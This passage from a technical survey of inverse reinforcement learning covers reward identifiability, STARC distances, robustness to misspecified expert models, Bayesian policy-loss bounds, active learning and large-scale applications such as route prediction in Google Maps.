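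The grid and sailing experts in these comparisons also followed optimal policies, so the tests provide little evidence of how well the methods handle the mistakes that the Boltzmann model was meant to explain. Ramachandran and Amir did use imperfect experts, but compared their method only with Ng and Russell's. A reward is supposed to remain useful when the environment changes, but the grid and sailing studies tested the apprentice in the environment where it had learned. Only the parser study applied learned rewards to new problems, in this case new sentences, and it tested just one of the three methods.

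## Checking the inferred reward

Researchers judge an inferred reward by its distance from the true reward, by the policy loss, by how often the learned policy agrees with the expert's, or by how well it predicts held-out demonstrations. Distance and policy loss require the true reward, so researchers can compute them only in tests where they chose that reward themselves. A user with recordings of a real expert has to rely on agreement and prediction, or on a posterior over rewards.

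### Distance between rewards

Euclidean distance ignores what the rewards imply for behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a family of distances, called STARC metrics, that ignore differences with no effect on the ranking of policies. One version works like this:

1. For each reward, compute the values of a fixed policy π, such as choosing at random, and replace r(s,a) with Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s).
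2. Divide the resulting numbers by their Euclidean length.
3. Take half the Euclidean distance between the two lists.

In the two-room world with rewards (0, 1), the random policy has a value of 0.5 in the left room and 1.5 in the right room. Step 1 gives 0.25 for the better action in each room and −0.25 for the worse one, and step 2 turns these into 0.5 and −0.5. The table compares four inferred rewards with the true reward.

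| Inferred reward | Euclidean distance | STARC distance | Policy loss from either room |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 6) | 7.07 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 100) | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.01, 0) | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |

Skalse and Abate prove that a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for a low worst-case loss, measured relative to the range of values policies can have under the true reward. The guarantee covers only one set of transition probabilities and one discount factor.

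### Policy loss and action agreement

Policy loss measures what usually matters to an apprentice, but its size depends on the scale of the reward. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum therefore require the absolute values of the reward weights to add up to 1. They average the loss over the starting states, including any from which the expert gave no demonstration.

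Action agreement is the share of states in which the learned policy and the expert's choose the same action. It can be badly misleading. On the sailing task, the policy learned by policy matching agreed with the expert's in 91% of states but performed far worse.

This can happen without any large penalty, for example in a corridor of ten cells. The expert always walks right and collects a reward of 1 when it leaves the last cell. The apprentice also walks right, except in the sixth cell, where it turns back. It agrees with the expert in nine of the ten cells, but it never reaches the reward if it starts in any of the first six.

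Low agreement can be equally misleading. On an open grid with many shortest routes to a goal, two policies may choose different actions in almost every state without either losing any reward. Ratia and colleagues warn about both problems.

### Predicting new demonstrations

Held-out likelihood is the probability the fitted model gives to demonstrations that were not used to fit it. At the fork, a reward fitted to eight moves to the right out of ten predicts that the expert goes right 80% of the time. If the expert then goes right in seven of ten new runs, the held-out log-likelihood is 7 ln 0.8 + 3 ln 0.2 = −6.39. Equal probabilities would score −6.93, and the best constant prediction, 70%, would score −6.11.

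All pairs of rewards on the line 0.9θ₂ − θ₁ = 1.386 get the same score on the test, but new runs from a changed environment can distinguish them. When the road to the right is one step longer, the rewards (−1.39, 0) still give an 80% probability of going right, but (20, 23.76) give 32%. If the expert goes right in eight of ten runs with the longer road, the log-likelihoods are −5.00 and −9.89, so the new runs are about 130 times as probable under (−1.39, 0). A user who expects the environment to change should therefore try to record a few demonstrations in a different one and keep them for testing.

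### What unlimited demonstrations reveal

Even with unlimited demonstrations from an expert who follows a Boltzmann policy exactly, a learner that knows β, the discount factor γ and the transition probabilities cannot determine the reward uniquely. As in the fork example, adding γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)h(s′) − h(s) to the reward leaves the expert's policy unchanged for any function h of the state. This change is called potential shaping, and h is the potential. Skalse and Abate prove that, for the Q* model of 2007, shaping is the only ambiguity in a reward that depends on the state and action. If the reward also depends on the next state, the expert's policy depends only on the reward's average over the possible next states, so the learner can't recover more than that average.

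Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, had proved the corresponding result for experts with the log-sum-exp backup. For any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any choice of state values v, exactly one reward produces both:

r(s,a) = (1/β) ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a)v(s′).

A world with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n free numbers, one for each state.

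*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward can be anything where the expert never goes. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one reward from the set using a least-squares criterion based on the expert's long-run behaviour. The selected reward is not necessarily the true one.

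Shaping does not change how policies rank in the original environment, because it changes the value of every policy from state s by the same amount, −h(s). An optimal expert reveals less than a Boltzmann expert. Skalse and Abate show that, except in trivial worlds, an optimal expert's policy does not determine how the suboptimal policies rank.

### A shaped reward that fails after a change

In the two-room world, take the optimal values as the potential, 1 on the left and 2 on the right. The rewards become:

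| | Left, stay | Left, switch | Right, stay | Right, switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shaped reward | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Under both rewards, the better action in each room is worth 0.5 more than the other, so the two rewards assign the same probability to any given set of demonstrations, whatever β is.

Now suppose somebody rewires the controls, so that "stay" moves the agent to the other room and "switch" leaves it where it is. Under the true reward, the agent should press "stay" on the left and "switch" on the right, which has value 1 from the left room and 2 from the right. Under the shaped reward, no action gives more than 0, and an apprentice can get 0 at every step by pressing "stay" on the right and "switch" on the left. This policy's true value is 0 from the left room and 1 from the right, the lowest of any policy. The STARC distance between the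 two rewards was 0 before the rewiring and is 1 after it.

In general, when the transition probabilities change from P to P̃, an apprentice with a shaped reward acts as if the true reward had an extra term,

γ Σₛ′ [P(s′|s,a) − P̃(s′|s,a)] h(s′).

A small change in the environment therefore does little damage if h is small, but the demonstrations do not limit h. Skalse and Abate prove that, in the worst case, the true and inferred rewards are at the maximum distance after any change in the discount factor, however slight, provided that actions have some effect. The same is true of changes in the transition probabilities if the reward can depend on the next state. A prior that keeps the rewards small limits h, and therefore the harm from a slight change.

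Requiring the reward to depend only on the state can also help. The shaped reward in the table assigns different values to the two actions in a room. In the two-room world, the only shaping that avoids this adds the same constant everywhere. Cao and colleagues give the general conditions under which a state-only reward is identifiable.

### Observing the expert in two environments

Cao and colleagues also prove that the reward is determined up to a constant if the learner knows the expert's policies for that reward under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities. Their proof uses the log-sum-exp backup, but the argument also works for Q*, because each policy still determines the reward up to shaping.

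*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that two environments are not "sufficiently different" to identify the reward if one potential in the first and another in the second turn the true reward into the same false one. In the two-room world, only constant potentials can do this for the original and rewired controls, so the learner could recover the reward by watching the expert under both sets of controls. It could also do so by watching two experts who share a reward but discount differently.

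The theorem assumes exact policies, but with real data the policies are estimated, so the two environments should differ a good deal. Cao and colleagues note that if the environments are nearly the same, the equations for the reward are ill-conditioned, and small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

### When β is wrong

With unlimited data and no prior, a wrong β does not harm planning, because it only rescales the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong β is the only error in the expert model guaranteed to leave the full ranking of policies correct.

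With a prior and little data, β matters more. On the nine-point grid at the fork, where each reward is −1, 0 or 1, the posterior mean changes as follows:

| Assumed β | Posterior mean | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (−0.19, 0.17) | 0.15 |
| 1 | (−0.60, 0.52) | 0.47 |
| 5 | (−0.69, −0.65) | −0.59 |

When β is too low, the demonstrations have little effect on the estimate, which stays close to the prior mean of zero. If β is too high, the expert's two moves to the left are hard to explain unless the two directions are almost equally good. The pair (−1, −1) comes closest to fitting and receives 71% of the posterior. The apprentice still prefers right to left, but if a third road with a known reward of 0 opens, an apprentice that assumed β = 5 takes it, while those that assumed other values go right.

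*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found a similar danger in simulations that combined demonstrations with other kinds of feedback. Assuming a β of 10 severely overestimated how rational the feedback was, and the inferred reward was poor.

### Experts who plan differently

A wrong discount factor is more serious than a wrong β because it changes more than the scale of the inferred rewards. Suppose a person at the fork can get a reward of 1 immediately by going left or 1.5 one step later by going right, and discounts by 0.5 per step. Going right is worth only 0.75, so the person favours left. A learner that is given the left-hand reward but uses a discount factor of 0.9 solves 0.9θ₂ − 1 = −0.25 and gets θ₂ = 0.83. This wrongly ranks the right-hand destination below the left-hand one, and more data would only increase the certainty of the estimate.

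Skalse and Abate show that, with the Boltzmann model or its main alternatives, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be nearly correct if the discount factor is even slightly wrong. The same is true of wrong transition probabilities if the reward can depend on the next state. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

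Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated such errors by changing one part of the Bellman equation at a time. Some of their simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes or their own control over events, and some weighted losses more heavily than gains. The main test used 20 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. Chan and colleagues scored each posterior by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the true reward. An observer who starts with a uniform prior and ignores the demonstrations scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

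Treating a biased person as a Boltzmann expert with β = 10 gave much worse results than using the correct model, and in some cases worse results than ignoring the demonstrations. In a grid example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon. Under the Boltzmann model, the inferred value of the small reward is nearly as high as that of the large one.

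A bias can also make behaviour more informative if the observer knows about it. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, with four possible rewards. Ignoring the demonstrations would give a log loss of ln 4, or 1.386. Observers with the correct model had a log loss of 1.383 when the driver planned seven steps ahead, 0.824 for five steps and 0.690 for three. The seven-step driver behaved similarly under all four rewards, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing about which reward it had.

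The observer's model of the bias need not be exact. In many of the tests, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann behavior. Even a model with the wrong kind of short-sightedness did better than the Boltzmann assumption. Learning the bias from the same demonstrations as the reward is harder. A person who goes right may want to go right and plan well, or may want to go left and plan against their own goal, and both produce the same demonstrations. Skalse and Abate cite impossibility theorems by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) for this joint problem.

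### Why Boltzmann noise is often good enough

Many imperfect experts do not follow the Boltzmann formula but still choose the best action more often than any other, and the model usually gives a good plan for them. With a separate reward for every state and action, the learner can reproduce any set of nonzero action frequencies. The fitted action values then rank the actions by frequency, so the optimal policy for the inferred reward picks the expert's most common action in each state. Skalse and Abate prove that, among experts who give every action some probability, the inferred reward always has the correct optimal policies if and only if the best actions are the most common.

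This explains why the method can tolerate noise whose distribution differs from the one it assumes, but not short-sightedness, since a short-sighted expert's most common action may be a bad one. This tolerance also depends on a flexible reward. With only a few features, the learner cannot match every action frequency, and an odd habit in one state can distort the inferred reward in others. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) places maximum causal entropy, the model with the log-sum-exp backup, between the Boltzmann and optimal models in robustness. A maximum causal entropy expert may favour a suboptimal action that leaves more choices open.

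Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, make a more quantitative case for optimism. They first show that when actions are continuous, maximum likelihood can infer a very wrong reward even if the expert is arbitrarily close to the assumed model in every state. But their construction changes the expert's probabilities at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

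Their positive result requires the logarithm of every action probability to curve downwards in θ at a rate of at least c. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most 2/c times the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's policy and the model's. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are, so improving the model reduces it and tightens the bound on the error.

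The bound can be loose. At the fork, with θ₁ fixed at 0 and β = 1, c is 0.81p(1 − p), where p is the most extreme probability that the allowed rewards can produce. 2/c is about 15 if the allowed rewards keep the probability between 20% and 80%, and about 250 if they let it reach 99%.

Hong and colleagues tested the idea with simulated biases on grids and with real people's demonstrations in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft landing game. Small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward in either case. But they set aside the problem of identifiability by assuming that only one reward fits, and they measured the error in the weights rather than the loss in a new environment.

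Skalse and Abate reach a more pessimistic conclusion partly because they require a guarantee for every possible reward, including those close to zero. In the two-room world with β = 1, an expert with rewards (0, 0.01) chooses the better action 50.125% of the time. A tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred preference, and reducing the sampling error to 0.125 percentage points takes about 160,000 decisions in a room. Skalse and Abate accept that such indifferent experts are unlikely. Their results on discounting are harder to dismiss, because people do differ in how far ahead they plan.

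### Bounding the policy loss

A user who does not know the true reward can't calculate the policy loss, but a posterior gives a distribution for it. Brown and Niekum's method, which works for any policy π, is as follows:

1. Draw N rewards from the posterior with a version of PolicyWalk that keeps the absolute weights adding up to 1.
2. For each sampled reward, find the optimal policy and calculate how much value π loses by comparison.
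3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a risk level α and report the loss a little above the position Nα in the list.

The small addition in step 4 accounts for sampling error. With a risk level of 95%, a confidence of 95% and 1,000 samples, it changes the reported loss from the 950th to the 961st. The formula assumes independent samples, so samples from a slowly moving random walk need thinning first.

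On the nine-point grid with β = 1, there is a 96% probability that going right at the fork loses nothing and a 99% probability that it loses at most 0.1. An older kind of bound uses only the largest difference in feature expectations between the expert and the apprentice. This bound also covers rewards that the demonstrations make very improbable, so it is usually much looser.

The bound's reliability depends on the expert model. If the apprentice at the fork takes the third road, with its known reward of 0, an observer who assumes β = 5 assigns a 94% probability to the apprentice losing nothing by that choice. With β = 1, that probability is 41%, and the probable loss is 0.9 or more.

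Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the posterior to choose the policy as well as to check it. They use linear programming to maximise a weighted combination of the expected value and the average value over the worst cases. Suppose a risky action is worth 3 with probability 0.9 and −10 with probability 0.1, while a safe one is always worth 1. The risky action has the higher expected value, 1.7, so an apprentice that plans for the posterior mean takes it. If the worst cases are the worst tenth, the weighted combination favours the safe action unless the expected value has more than 94% of the weight.

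### Asking for more demonstrations

If the bound is too high, the learner can ask the expert for more demonstrations and use the posterior to help decide where it needs them. Lopes and colleagues introduced this idea in 2009. Their learner asks the expert for the right action in a single state.

A good question has an answer that depends on the reward. Suppose two rewards are equally probable. In state A, both predict that the expert goes right half the time. In state B, one predicts 90% and the other 10%. The learner is equally unsure of the answer in both states, but only the answer in B would help it tell the two rewards apart. The expected information gain is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the reward were known. It is zero for A and 0.37 for B, in units where the uncertainty of a fair coin toss is 0.69.

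*Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to whole trajectories, which are often more natural for people to demonstrate than isolated actions. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adapts the criterion to aim directly at a low policy loss with high probability, and gives the first such guarantee for experts who make mistakes.

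Asking more questions in the same environment cannot remove the ambiguity that shaping causes, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the environment in which the expert acts. The expert uses the log-sum-exp backup with a known β. The learner tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

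The method was tested on random MDPs with 20 states, five actions and ten training environments. After 100 demonstrated trajectories, the worst policy loss was measured over 1,000 new environments. The losses in the table are multiplied by 100.

| Method | Training environments evenly different | Training environments unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
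| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Active choice helped most when some environments were nearly redundant and others were unusual. The last two rows weaken the usual argument for IRL, because a reward learned in a single environment transferred worse than a direct copy of the expert's policy. IRL was clearly better only when the expert had acted in several environments.

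In a second test, with 100 mazes, active choice without a warm-up did as well with 20 trajectories as taking them from each maze in turn did with 100. It often picked mazes where the expert could not reach any goal and so wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were equally good. Villin and colleagues also prove that, after the warm-up, the loss falls roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, regardless of how many environments are available. But in a new environment, part of the loss may depend on aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and more demonstrations in them do not reduce that part.

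## Large state spaces and rewards with many parameters

The 24-by-24 grid in the comparison of computation has only 576 states because each state records only the agent's cell. Most real problems need more variables, and each one multiplies the number of states by the number of values it can take. In Choi and Kim's car race, for example, the state also includes a speed of 0, 1 or 2 in each of two directions, which makes nine times as many states. The table adds these speeds to the grid, then a fuel gauge with ten levels, then the cell of a second vehicle. It shows the number of multiplications in one sweep of value iteration if there are four actions, each leading to at most four next states.

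| The state records | States | Multiplications, full table | Multiplications, zeros skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell | 576 | 1.3 million | 9,200 |
| Cell and speeds | 5,184 | 107 million | 83,000 |
| Cell, speeds and fuel | 51,840 | 10.7 billion | 829,000 |
| All of these and a second vehicle | 29.9 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 478 million |

A program that skips the zeros can still plan in the largest of these problems. With γ = 0.99, the same 688 sweeps take about 33 seconds at ten billion multiplications a second. But an IRL method must plan repeatedly. A hundred gradient steps would take 55 minutes, and 10,000 PolicyWalk steps that each require planning would take nearly four days.

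Inverting I − γP^π is the faster way to get derivatives on small grids, but it becomes impractical sooner. With 51,840 states, the inverse fills more than 21 gigabytes and takes roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁴ multiplications. The learner then has to return to repeated substitution, which needs an extra set of sweeps for each weight.

### Planning less at each update

The simplest way to reduce computation is a warm start, which begins value iteration from the previous action values instead of from zero. Suppose the rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so action values can be as large as 100, and they must be accurate to within 0.1. Starting from zero takes 688 sweeps. If an update changes no reward by more than 0.01, Neu and Szepesvári's bound implies that Q* changes by at most 1. The old values are then wrong by at most 1.1, and 239 sweeps are enough. If no reward changes by more than 0.001, 69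 sweeps are enough. Warm starts therefore remove the most sweeps per update when the learner takes small steps, but smaller steps also mean more updates.

Choi and Kim avoid some of the planning by reusing stored policies. Each policy is optimal for a region of rewards, defined by linear inequalities that require the policy's chosen action to be at least as good as any other. After each gradient step, the program checks whether the new weights are still in the current policy's region. If not, it searches the regions of the other stored policies, and it plans only if none of them contains the new weights. At the fork, going right is optimal whenever 0.9θ₂ ≥ θ₁, so the program plans only once if the weights stay on that side of the line.

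On the 24-by-24 grid with 36 weights, checking one region takes about 83,000 multiplications, while value iteration takes 6.3 million even if it skips the zeros. Choi and Kim measured a speed-up of 1.5 to 4.2 times, but it probably shrinks in larger problems, because a stored policy can be reused only if it is still optimal in every state. With 50,000 states, even a small step is likely to change the best action in at least one of them.

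Another option is to plan only near the demonstrations. *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration* (Michini, 2013) does this with real-time dynamic programming. The algorithm starts with the states the expert visited and those one step away, and runs value iteration only on these. It then simulates an agent that follows the resulting plan, adds the states the agent reaches and their neighbours, and plans again. It stops when a simulation adds no new states. On large grids, this was at least about ten times as fast as exact planning. The amount of computation depends mainly on how much of the state space the demonstrations cover, but the learner gets no values for the states it leaves out.

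The learner can also limit how far ahead it plans. Ten sweeps take about a seventieth of the computation of 688, but a reward eleven steps away then has no effect on the plan. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* notes that MacGlashan and Littman used a limited horizon in 2015 and assumed zero reward beyond it. The Google Maps method instead uses a planner that needs less computation for the rest of the route.

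A more radical change is to plan for a fixed list of rewards before the search begins. *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Michini and How, 2012) explains the demonstrations as movement towards a series of subgoals, each with a positive reward in one state and zero reward everywhere else. Only states that the expert visited can be subgoals, so the program plans once for each and reuses the results throughout the search.

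They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 75 recorded actions. The initial planning took 15.3 seconds and each later iteration took 0.21 seconds, compared with 3.27 seconds per iteration for Bayesian IRL. According to Michini's thesis, the totals were 17 seconds for the new method and 344 seconds for Bayesian IRL. Abbeel and Ng's method also took 17 seconds. The new method needs more computation as the number of different states in the demonstrations grows. Its clearer advantage is that it can explain an expert who runs several errands and returns to the starting point, which no single reward over positions can do.

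### Slow sampling in many dimensions

Even with fast planning, PolicyWalk needs many steps when there are many weights, because each step changes only one weight by a fixed amount δ. Suppose there are 1,000 weights between −1 and 1, and δ is 0.1. Moving every weight by 1 would take 10,000 steps if every step went in the right direction. But a random walk often reverses, so it needs about 10² = 100 steps to move one weight by 1, or about 100,000 steps for all the weights, not counting rejected proposals.

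The walk would take 3.8 days at 3.27 seconds a step, the time Michini measured on the 400-state grid. Planning only when the optimal policy changes would shorten the walk.

Features shorten the walk in proportion to the number of weights they remove. With 64 weights instead of 1,000, the same calculation gives 6,400 steps. A gradient method reduces the work further by changing all the weights at once, so the number of planning problems need not grow with the number of weights. Choi and Kim's MAP search handled 1,024 weights this way, but it does not show how uncertain the reward is.

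Michini and How (2012), in *Improving the efficiency of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning*, kept the random walk but changed how often it proposes changes to each state's reward. They write that the original algorithm's inefficiencies "prohibit its use for even moderate problem sizes". Much of the inefficiency comes from states far from the demonstrations, where changing the reward barely affects the posterior. The walk therefore accepts almost every proposal there, and the estimate drifts.

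Their version picks a state at random but changes its reward only with a probability that depends on how close the state is to those the expert visited. Otherwise, it draws another state. Closeness is the sum of exp(−d²/2σ²) over the expert's visits, where d is the distance in cells, scaled so that the highest total is 1. With σ = 1, a visit one cell away counts 0.61 as much as a visit to the state itself, and a visit three cells away counts 0.01 as much. With σ = 0.1, even a visit to the next cell adds almost nothing.

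With this change, a very long walk would still approach the same posterior, because it still proposes each move as often as its reverse. In a short run, however, distant rewards stay close to their starting values, which the method sets at the peak of the prior.

Michini and How's other change, cooling, does alter the result. Cooling raises the ratio of posterior probabilities in the acceptance rule to a power that grows during the run. In the thesis experiment, the power starts at 25 and increases by one every 50 iterations. The original walk accepts a reward half as probable as the current one 50% of the time, while the cooled walk initially accepts it about once in 34 million tries. The cooled walk therefore moves towards a peak of the posterior, and its samples no longer represent the posterior's uncertainty. ValueWalk is a better choice for a user who needs the whole posterior.

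Michini tested both changes on a 15-by-15 grid divided into five rooms, with 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each. The expert always started in the same cell and acted at random 5% of the time. The original algorithm needed about 600 iterations, and its final policy disagreed with roughly 500 of the 5,000 recorded actions. Cooling made it about three times as fast without changing the final error. Adding the distance rule made it about ten times as fast and cut the error by about half.

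That is close to the best possible score. If each state has one best action among the four, about 190 of the recorded actions were the expert's random mistakes. But the test counted disagreements only in states the expert had visited, so ignoring the other rooms did not affect the score. An apprentice that might have to enter an unvisited room would rely mostly on the prior. The smaller σ led to faster convergence but more errors.

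### Rewards that are not linear in the features

Reducing the number of weights works only if the remaining features can express what the expert wants. Suppose a driver likes to go fast except near the police. Driving fast has a reward of 1 on an empty road and −1 near a police car, and driving slowly always has a reward of 0. A linear reward with one feature for driving fast and another for being near the police must have weights of 1 and 0 to fit every case except driving fast near the police, which it then gives a reward of 1 instead of −1.

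A third feature for the combination would fix this, but 50 features have 1,225 pairs, and the designer may not know which pairs matter. Including all of them would again give the reward too many weights.

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2011), in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, avoid the list of combinations by using a Gaussian process as the prior. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points have a joint normal distribution. Here the points are lists of feature values and the function is the reward. The covariance between the rewards at points x and x′ is

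v exp(−½ Σₖ λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²),

where v is the overall variance and λₖ sets how much feature k matters. If two states differ by 1 in a single feature, the correlation between their rewards is 1 when λₖ = 0, 0.61 when λₖ = 1 and 0.007 when λₖ = 10. States with similar relevant features therefore tend to have similar rewards, but the reward can have almost any shape. The method learns v and the λ values along with the reward, and a prior on the λ values pushes those of irrelevant features towards zero.

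The calculation works as follows:

1. Choose m feature points and give each a trial reward. Call the list of these rewards u.
2. Compute the rewards of all states as r = KᵣᵤKᵤᵤ⁻¹u, where Kᵤᵤ holds the covariances among the m points and Kᵣᵤ those between the states and the points.
3. Plan for r and calculate the likelihood of the demonstrations.
4. Adjust u, v and the λ values by a gradient method to increase the likelihood times the prior.

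This is a form of MAP estimation with the maximum entropy likelihood in place of Ramachandran and Amir's. With m points, inverting Kᵤᵤ takes about m³ multiplications. Using all 1,024 states of a 32-by-32 grid as points would take about a billion multiplications per step, while 128 points would take about two million. Levine and colleagues use the states in the demonstrations plus some random ones. Using this subset makes the flexible prior practical to compute, but the learner still has to plan at every step.

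Their main test placed coloured objects at random on a 32-by-32 grid. The reward was positive in cells within three steps of one colour and two steps of another, negative in cells close only to the first colour and zero elsewhere. Other colours did not affect the reward. Even the simplest version had 128 binary features. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned reward led to policies as good as those from the true reward, including on new grids and with more irrelevant colours. Maximum entropy IRL with a linear reward did worse, even with a prior that favoured few nonzero weights.

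On a simulated motorway, the expert drove fast but slowed down near police vehicles. With yes-or-no features, the Gaussian process did only slightly better than the linear methods on the original road but much better on new ones. The linear methods had apparently learned rewards that worked for the traffic on the original road but missed the connection between police and speed. The Gaussian process also did well with demonstrations from human drivers.

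Levine and colleagues acknowledge that these tests favour the Gaussian process. They chose tasks that are difficult for linear rewards, and expect maximum entropy IRL to do about as well when good features are already known. They did not compare it with Bayesian IRL, policy matching or maximum likelihood IRL. Learning the λ values usually makes the problem non-convex, so the search may need several random restarts.

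### Route choice in Google Maps

The Google Maps study had a huge state space and a reward with a huge number of parameters. Its states are about 200 million road segments, and its actions are the possible turns. The study used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for validation. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 segments.

The best turn depends on the driver's destination, so each destination is a different planning problem. This is a strong practical reason to learn a reward rather than a policy. With three turns per segment, a table of rewards for every turn has 600 million entries and works for all destinations, while a table of policies for every destination would have 1.2 × 10¹⁷. An ordinary route-finding algorithm can then use the learned rewards to plan each requested route.

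The study combined several ways to reduce the computation needed for planning. It divided the world into regions, each with its own reward parameters, and trained the regions in parallel. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* explains that each region had to be at least as large as a metropolitan area. Within a region, the researchers merged any segment that had only one exit into the next segment, and split junctions with many exits into smaller ones. In one test, this reduced the network from 124,402 nodes to 84,944 and made training 2.7 times as fast, with practically no change in accuracy.

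They also gave maximum entropy IRL a warm start. Its usual starting values are informative only at the destination, so information has to spread outwards one segment per sweep. Setting each segment's starting value to the value of its best route to the destination made training 16% faster.

Some ideas that require fewer multiplications in theory did not reduce running time. A direct linear solver helped only on networks of up to about 10,000 nodes. A compact format that stored only existing turns was 50 times slower than a padded table, because the hardware handles regular tables much more efficiently.

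### Bayesian IRL as a horizon of one step

The study's algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning (RHIP), is the compromise described earlier between Bayesian IRL and maximum entropy IRL. The modelled driver considers every route for H steps, where H = 1 gives Bayesian IRL and unlimited H gives maximum entropy IRL. RHIP first finds the best route from every segment to the destination, then runs H log-sum-exp backups starting from the values of these routes.

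With H = 1, the value of each turn is its immediate reward plus the value of the best route afterwards. This value is Q*, so the driver's first choice follows Ramachandran and Amir's Boltzmann model. With H = 0, the driver always takes the best route, and the method becomes maximum margin planning if the reward includes that method's margin terms.

In the earlier example of three equally good routes from A to B, two of which split at C, a horizon of two steps is enough to give the maximum entropy result. The backup at C then includes both onward roads, which adds ln 2 to the value of going to C, so each route has probability one third.

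The table shows the percentage of trips in nine metropolitan areas for which each method predicted the whole route correctly. The "sparse" reward has a separate parameter for every edge in the road graph, and a penalty keeps most of these parameters at zero.

| Vehicle and reward | Bayesian | Maximum entropy | RHIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, linear | 45.24 | 45.21 | 45.52 |
| Car, sparse | 49.00 | 49.22 | 49.26 |
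| Car, neural network | 46.17 | 45.44 | 46.26 |
| Car, network and sparse | 49.88 | 50.07 | 50.30 |
| Two-wheeler, linear | 49.33 | 49.14 | 49.43 |
| Two-wheeler, sparse | 53.75 | 54.01 | 54.08 |
| Two-wheeler, neural network | 49.73 | 49.61 | 50.00 |
| Two-wheeler, network and sparse | 55.46 | 54.90 | 55.64 |

RHIP came first in every row, but the form of the reward mattered much more than the planner. Changing from a linear reward to the combined one added nearly five percentage points for cars, while RHIP's lead over the next best method with the combined reward was only 0.23 points. Neither that lead (p = 0.051) nor the 0.18-point lead on two-wheelers (p = 0.122) is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers also tried three horizons for RHIP, which may have given it a slight advantage.

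The Bayesian IRL column gives results for the MAP version, which does not sample from the posterior. The results show that Ramachandran and Amir's model of the expert works on a very large problem, but they do not show that PolicyWalk, their sampling algorithm, could handle one.

For the worldwide car model, the researchers used RHIP with the combined reward, which has about 360 million parameters. Training took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years. The model predicted 49.58% of routes exactly, compared with 42.83% for travel times with hand-tuned penalties and 38.91% for the fastest route.

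Because the reward has a parameter for every edge, it can compensate for errors in the model of the environment, so some of the learned parameters do not describe drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave that segment a large positive reward, which cancelled the map's error. This improves the suggested routes, but it is not evidence that drivers prefer roads with gates.

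### Work since the Google Maps study

RHIP uses the same horizon everywhere, although people may plan further ahead in some situations than in others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, let the horizon vary with the state. They studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway. They train several policies on one shared reward. Each policy adds up the rewards over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate of what comes after. A separate network sets each policy's weight in each state.

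They compared the new model with adversarial IRL, which learns a reward by training a classifier to distinguish real behaviour from behaviour generated by its own model. In episodes not used for training, the new model's most probable action matched the person's 64.7% of the time on the crossing task, compared with 54.9% for adversarial IRL. On the motorway task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%.

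These gains are much larger than RHIP's, but they do not show that the reward is better. Kim and colleagues give the policies equal weight while learning the reward, and only afterwards fit the network to people's recorded actions. A mixture of policies can also fit behaviour more closely than one policy for reasons unrelated to foresight.

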